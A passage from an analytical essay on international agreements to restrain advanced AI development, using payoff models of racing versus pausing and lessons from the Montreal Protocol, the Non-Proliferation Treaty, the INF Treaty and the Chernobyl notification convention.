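Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since 57 is more than 50 and 28 is more than 6. Both therefore race and get 28 points each, although both would have had 50 if they had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments come to believe that losing control would be four times as bad, the results change:

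| *C* = 400 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −31, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −31 | −18, −18 |

A now prefers to pause if it is sure that B will. But if A expects B to race, it will race too, because racing would give it −18 and pausing −31. This is a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. With these settings, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when *C* passes about 160. When *C* is above about 890, each state would pause even if the other raced.

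Verification is very useful in a trust dilemma. When *C* is 400, A should pause if it thinks there is a little over a 30% chance that B will do the same. When *C* is 200, A needs to be about 79% sure, so good inspections could determine whether it pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains 7 points by racing even if inspectors have proved that B has paused, so an agreement would also have to impose a penalty worth more than 7 points. Inspectors would then help by identifying violators.

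The probability of losing control matters as much as the harm that would result (*C*). If governments put the probability at 3% instead of 15% and nothing else changed, *C* would have to reach about 1,200 before mutual restraint could last. Expert estimates of the probability differ by more than the gap between these two figures, so two governments could read the same evidence and face different dilemmas.

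Restraint is also harder when one state is ahead of the other. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call "subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Chris McGuire, quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

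A government may race to build superintelligence even if it takes the risk of extinction seriously. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. These leaders consider Chinese military dominance as bad as extinction, so they build it. The same reasoning would favour restraint if inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was below 10%.

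Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is really a trust dilemma. People want to win because they expect superintelligence to overpower any army, but a system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it, and rivals might go to war to stop it from being built. This is a good argument against racing for military dominance, but it is less likely to persuade a government that expects AI to bring gradual economic gains and thinks it can correct mistakes as they arise.

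Real competitors can also change speed as they watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that face a risk of disaster once the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only slowing down is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. Faster safety research favours restraint, while secrecy undermines it because a company that hides its newest system can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

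Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI put humanity at risk, the new government institutes for AI safety, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But much of this evidence concerns scientists and the public rather than governments, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and later called for a ban on superintelligence. Their mathematics does not depend on this affiliation, but their reading of the political trend may be optimistic.

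### Whose effort counts

A global public good benefits every country, including those that do not pay for it. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett groups these goods by whose effort determines the result. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total effort of all countries. Developing a new vaccine depends on the single best effort, because one successful team is enough. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it.

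Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-participant good, since a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone. He expects governments to spend too little on prevention, because each receives only part of the benefit and cannot rely on the others, and to spend more on vaccine stockpiles, which protect their own people. Pathogen control needs minimum standards that apply everywhere, and money for countries that cannot meet them. But it also depends on total effort, because each laboratory that becomes safer lowers the overall risk even if others remain careless. Governments can therefore start before every country takes part.

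States' financial contributions should be compulsory. According to figures Barrett uses, about $98 million in international aid for smallpox eradication helped bring benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year. Yet only about a third of that aid was mandatory, and the campaign nearly failed, partly because governments gave so little voluntarily.

Vaccine development depends less on law, at least for a disease that people in rich countries fear. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for research on both main polio vaccines, which doctors now use around the world. Law is more useful for deciding who gets a vaccine and on what terms, as the dispute over pathogen samples shows. Research on controlling AI also depends less on law, because a method that one team discovers and publishes could protect everyone.

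Like disease eradication, a halt to advanced AI depends on the weakest participant, but the incentives can be the opposite. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because everyone, including that country, could then stop vaccinating. If only one country were still developing superintelligence, it might have more reason to continue because it would have no competitors left. A halt therefore needs every capable state to take part and, unless they all fear losing control of the AI enough to stop, a penalty that outweighs what a state could gain by continuing. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett treats mutual restraint, or agreement on what states ought not to do, as a separate category.

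### Why the Montreal Protocol held

Rhodes and Kemp found that treaties on catastrophic risks often lack clear means of enforcement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is a successful exception among environmental treaties. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010.

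The original Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. It would take effect only when at least 11 countries, with two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make the cuts alone. Members also restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them.

Those restrictions put more pressure on non-members as the treaty grew. If staying out saves a country 10 units but costs it 1 unit of lost trade for each member, it gains by staying out when there are five members but loses 10 units when there are 20. From 1990 the richer members also paid developing countries the extra cost of complying, and they had contributed $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote. The trade rules and payments turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country wanted to join if enough others did.

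The Montreal Protocol faced easier conditions than an AI treaty would. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to a danger that people could understand, scientific agreement about its cause, and reasonable substitutes for CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth 170 times its costs, and that American cuts alone would bring benefits worth 65 times their cost. By contrast, a country that halted AI development alone would mostly give up its lead.

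Cheating was also easier to detect than a secret AI training run would be, because it released banned chemicals that foreign scientists could measure in the atmosphere, and a training run does not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

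### Why most states kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

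About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty is part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons, though many members had never wanted them. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. For many states the choice was probably a trust dilemma, because they were content without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours had none, and inspections could reassure them of that.

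North Korea valued a bomb more than anything the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but China, North Korea's main trading partner, never wanted them to bring down the government. In 2024 Russia ended the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions by vetoing its renewal. Outside analysts estimate that North Korea now has about 50 warheads.

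The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that a treaty can survive with a few states outside it. Other governments can tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea because they can deter it, but nobody knows how to deter a superintelligence that has escaped its makers' control. The NPT also let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a halt to advanced AI development would require the leading developers to give up what they most want. The NPT is therefore a better model for denying dangerous tools to newcomers than for restraining the United States and China.

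### The missile treaty that the United States left

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each inspected the other's sites until 2001.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. After years of fruitless talks, the United States left the treaty in August 2019. It also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

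American intelligence had detected what it considered a violation, but the treaty gave the United States no effective way to penalize it short of withdrawing. The treaty is probably the closest precedent for a halt agreed mainly between the United States and China. Such an agreement would need penalties that either country could impose without ending it, and it would have to bring in the next most capable countries before they caught up.

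### Rules made by a few

Smaller states have good reason to distrust rules that stronger states write. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, condemned the system as "nuclear apartheid". The treaty still gives five members a privileged status as nuclear-weapon states, and the world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

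Governments now make the same complaint about AI. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. At the BRICS summit in July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. The halt agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is open to this objection because its Council consists of two founding powers.

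In biology, the Non-Aligned Movement has long made the same complaint about export controls, as Indonesia did about vaccines made from its virus samples.

Compulsion also falls mainly on weaker states. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea, but never on a permanent member. Unequal enforcement may be better than none in a single emergency where a laboratory threatens everyone, but it gives other governments a reason to hide their laboratories or find a deterrent. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO's bombing in 2011 helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya had been foolish to disarm.

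One way to persuade states to join an agreement is to share the benefits of advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if it won the race to develop the technology. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They would have to agree before they knew who was winning, because the country in the lead would no longer have a reason to share. The winner would also have little reason to keep its promise, so the loser would need a stronger safeguard, such as computing power on its own territory. Countries with no chance of winning would gain even more from a guaranteed share, but most have little to bargain with.

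An AI treaty could give developing countries a vote. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries has an executive committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) counts equity among the main reasons for the treaty's success. An AI treaty could use the same voting rule for its budget, and perhaps for its technical limits, although the United States and China would probably insist on a veto over the limits.

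Great powers can also accept the same inspections as everyone else. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no member special privileges, and its inspectors watched the United States destroy its chemical weapons. WHO teams regularly inspect the American and Russian laboratories that hold the last known smallpox stocks. These precedents are encouraging for biology but less so for AI, because the United States and Russia had little use for their old chemical weapons, while AI systems are among the most valuable things AI companies own.

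### A club or a universal treaty

States can begin with a small group and make membership worth having. *Earth stewardship* describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate club, whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders would not get. An AI club could offer advanced chips instead, as in Belfield's plan for an allied partnership to build AI. The partnership would have three tiers of membership, and countries that contributed more would get earlier access and more technology.

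A club of states works only if outsiders need what it controls. Barrett describes how the members of an Atlantic tuna agreement used trade restrictions to try to stop overfishing, but there were only about 35 members, so a fishing country could sell its catch elsewhere or at home. Chip restrictions are stronger because the supply chain depends on few suppliers, but they weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

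The threat of trade restrictions must also be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. A chip embargo reduces exporters' sales, giving them a reason to lobby against it. Non-members may also see it as a way to protect the members' lead, especially if the members keep building more capable systems.

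Rules about equipment may be easier to enforce than rules about behaviour. For decades, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers could discharge near the coast, but they could rarely check what a ship did at sea. In the 1970s they agreed instead to require separate tanks for oil and ballast water. Any port could see whether a ship had them and turn it away if it did not. As more ports did this, more owners bought ships with separate tanks, and by 2003 the agreement covered almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage. This approach suits states, which Barrett describes as very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination. Chips that report their location could spread as tankers with separate tanks did, if large buyers and data centres refused to use any others.

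For AI, the club must include both the United States and China. A club of American allies could slow Chinese developers, but they would still have every reason to race. A treaty that copied Montreal's two-thirds threshold for entry into force, but applied it to AI computing power, could take effect without China, because the United States has about 75% of that power and would need only ten small countries to join it. China has about 15%, so only a threshold above 85% would require both powers.

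Pathogen control needs wider membership from the start than AI control does, because many more countries have suitable laboratories and members have no scarce product like chips to withhold from outsiders. Withholding vaccines or outbreak data would endanger members too. Universal rules can be modest at first, with smaller groups of states accepting stricter ones. A small group can grow into a universal treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did, but that treaty grew because its founders paid other states to join and made the same cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals themselves.

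### What a serious accident would change

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to warn others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border, and another on emergency help. The convention on warnings took effect a month later.

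States quickly agreed to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident because everyone could see the problem after Chernobyl and a duty to warn places little burden on them. The convention did not close any reactors or give foreign inspectors the power to close them. A separate convention on nuclear safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

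The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 had no such result, and that December the United States tried to end the BWC talks on inspections. Congress later approved $5.6 billion for vaccines and treatments against biological and other unconventional weapons. Barrett's theory predicts this kind of spending on self-protection. The American government already believed that inspections would not catch attackers, and because the investigation led to one of its own laboratories, it had no foreign government to bargain with.

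An AI accident would probably lead first to better warnings, as Chernobyl did. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel two months after the attack on Hugging Face, although they had already decided in May to hold talks. Limits on development would become more likely if the accident frightened both governments and neither could blame it on the other's carelessness. In the model's terms, the accident would have to raise *C* or the chance of losing control for both governments.

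An accident can also make states want a technology more, by showing how powerful it is. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, some generals would conclude that they needed a more powerful one. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima persuaded many scientists that atomic energy needed international control, but it also persuaded Stalin to build a bomb as fast as he could.
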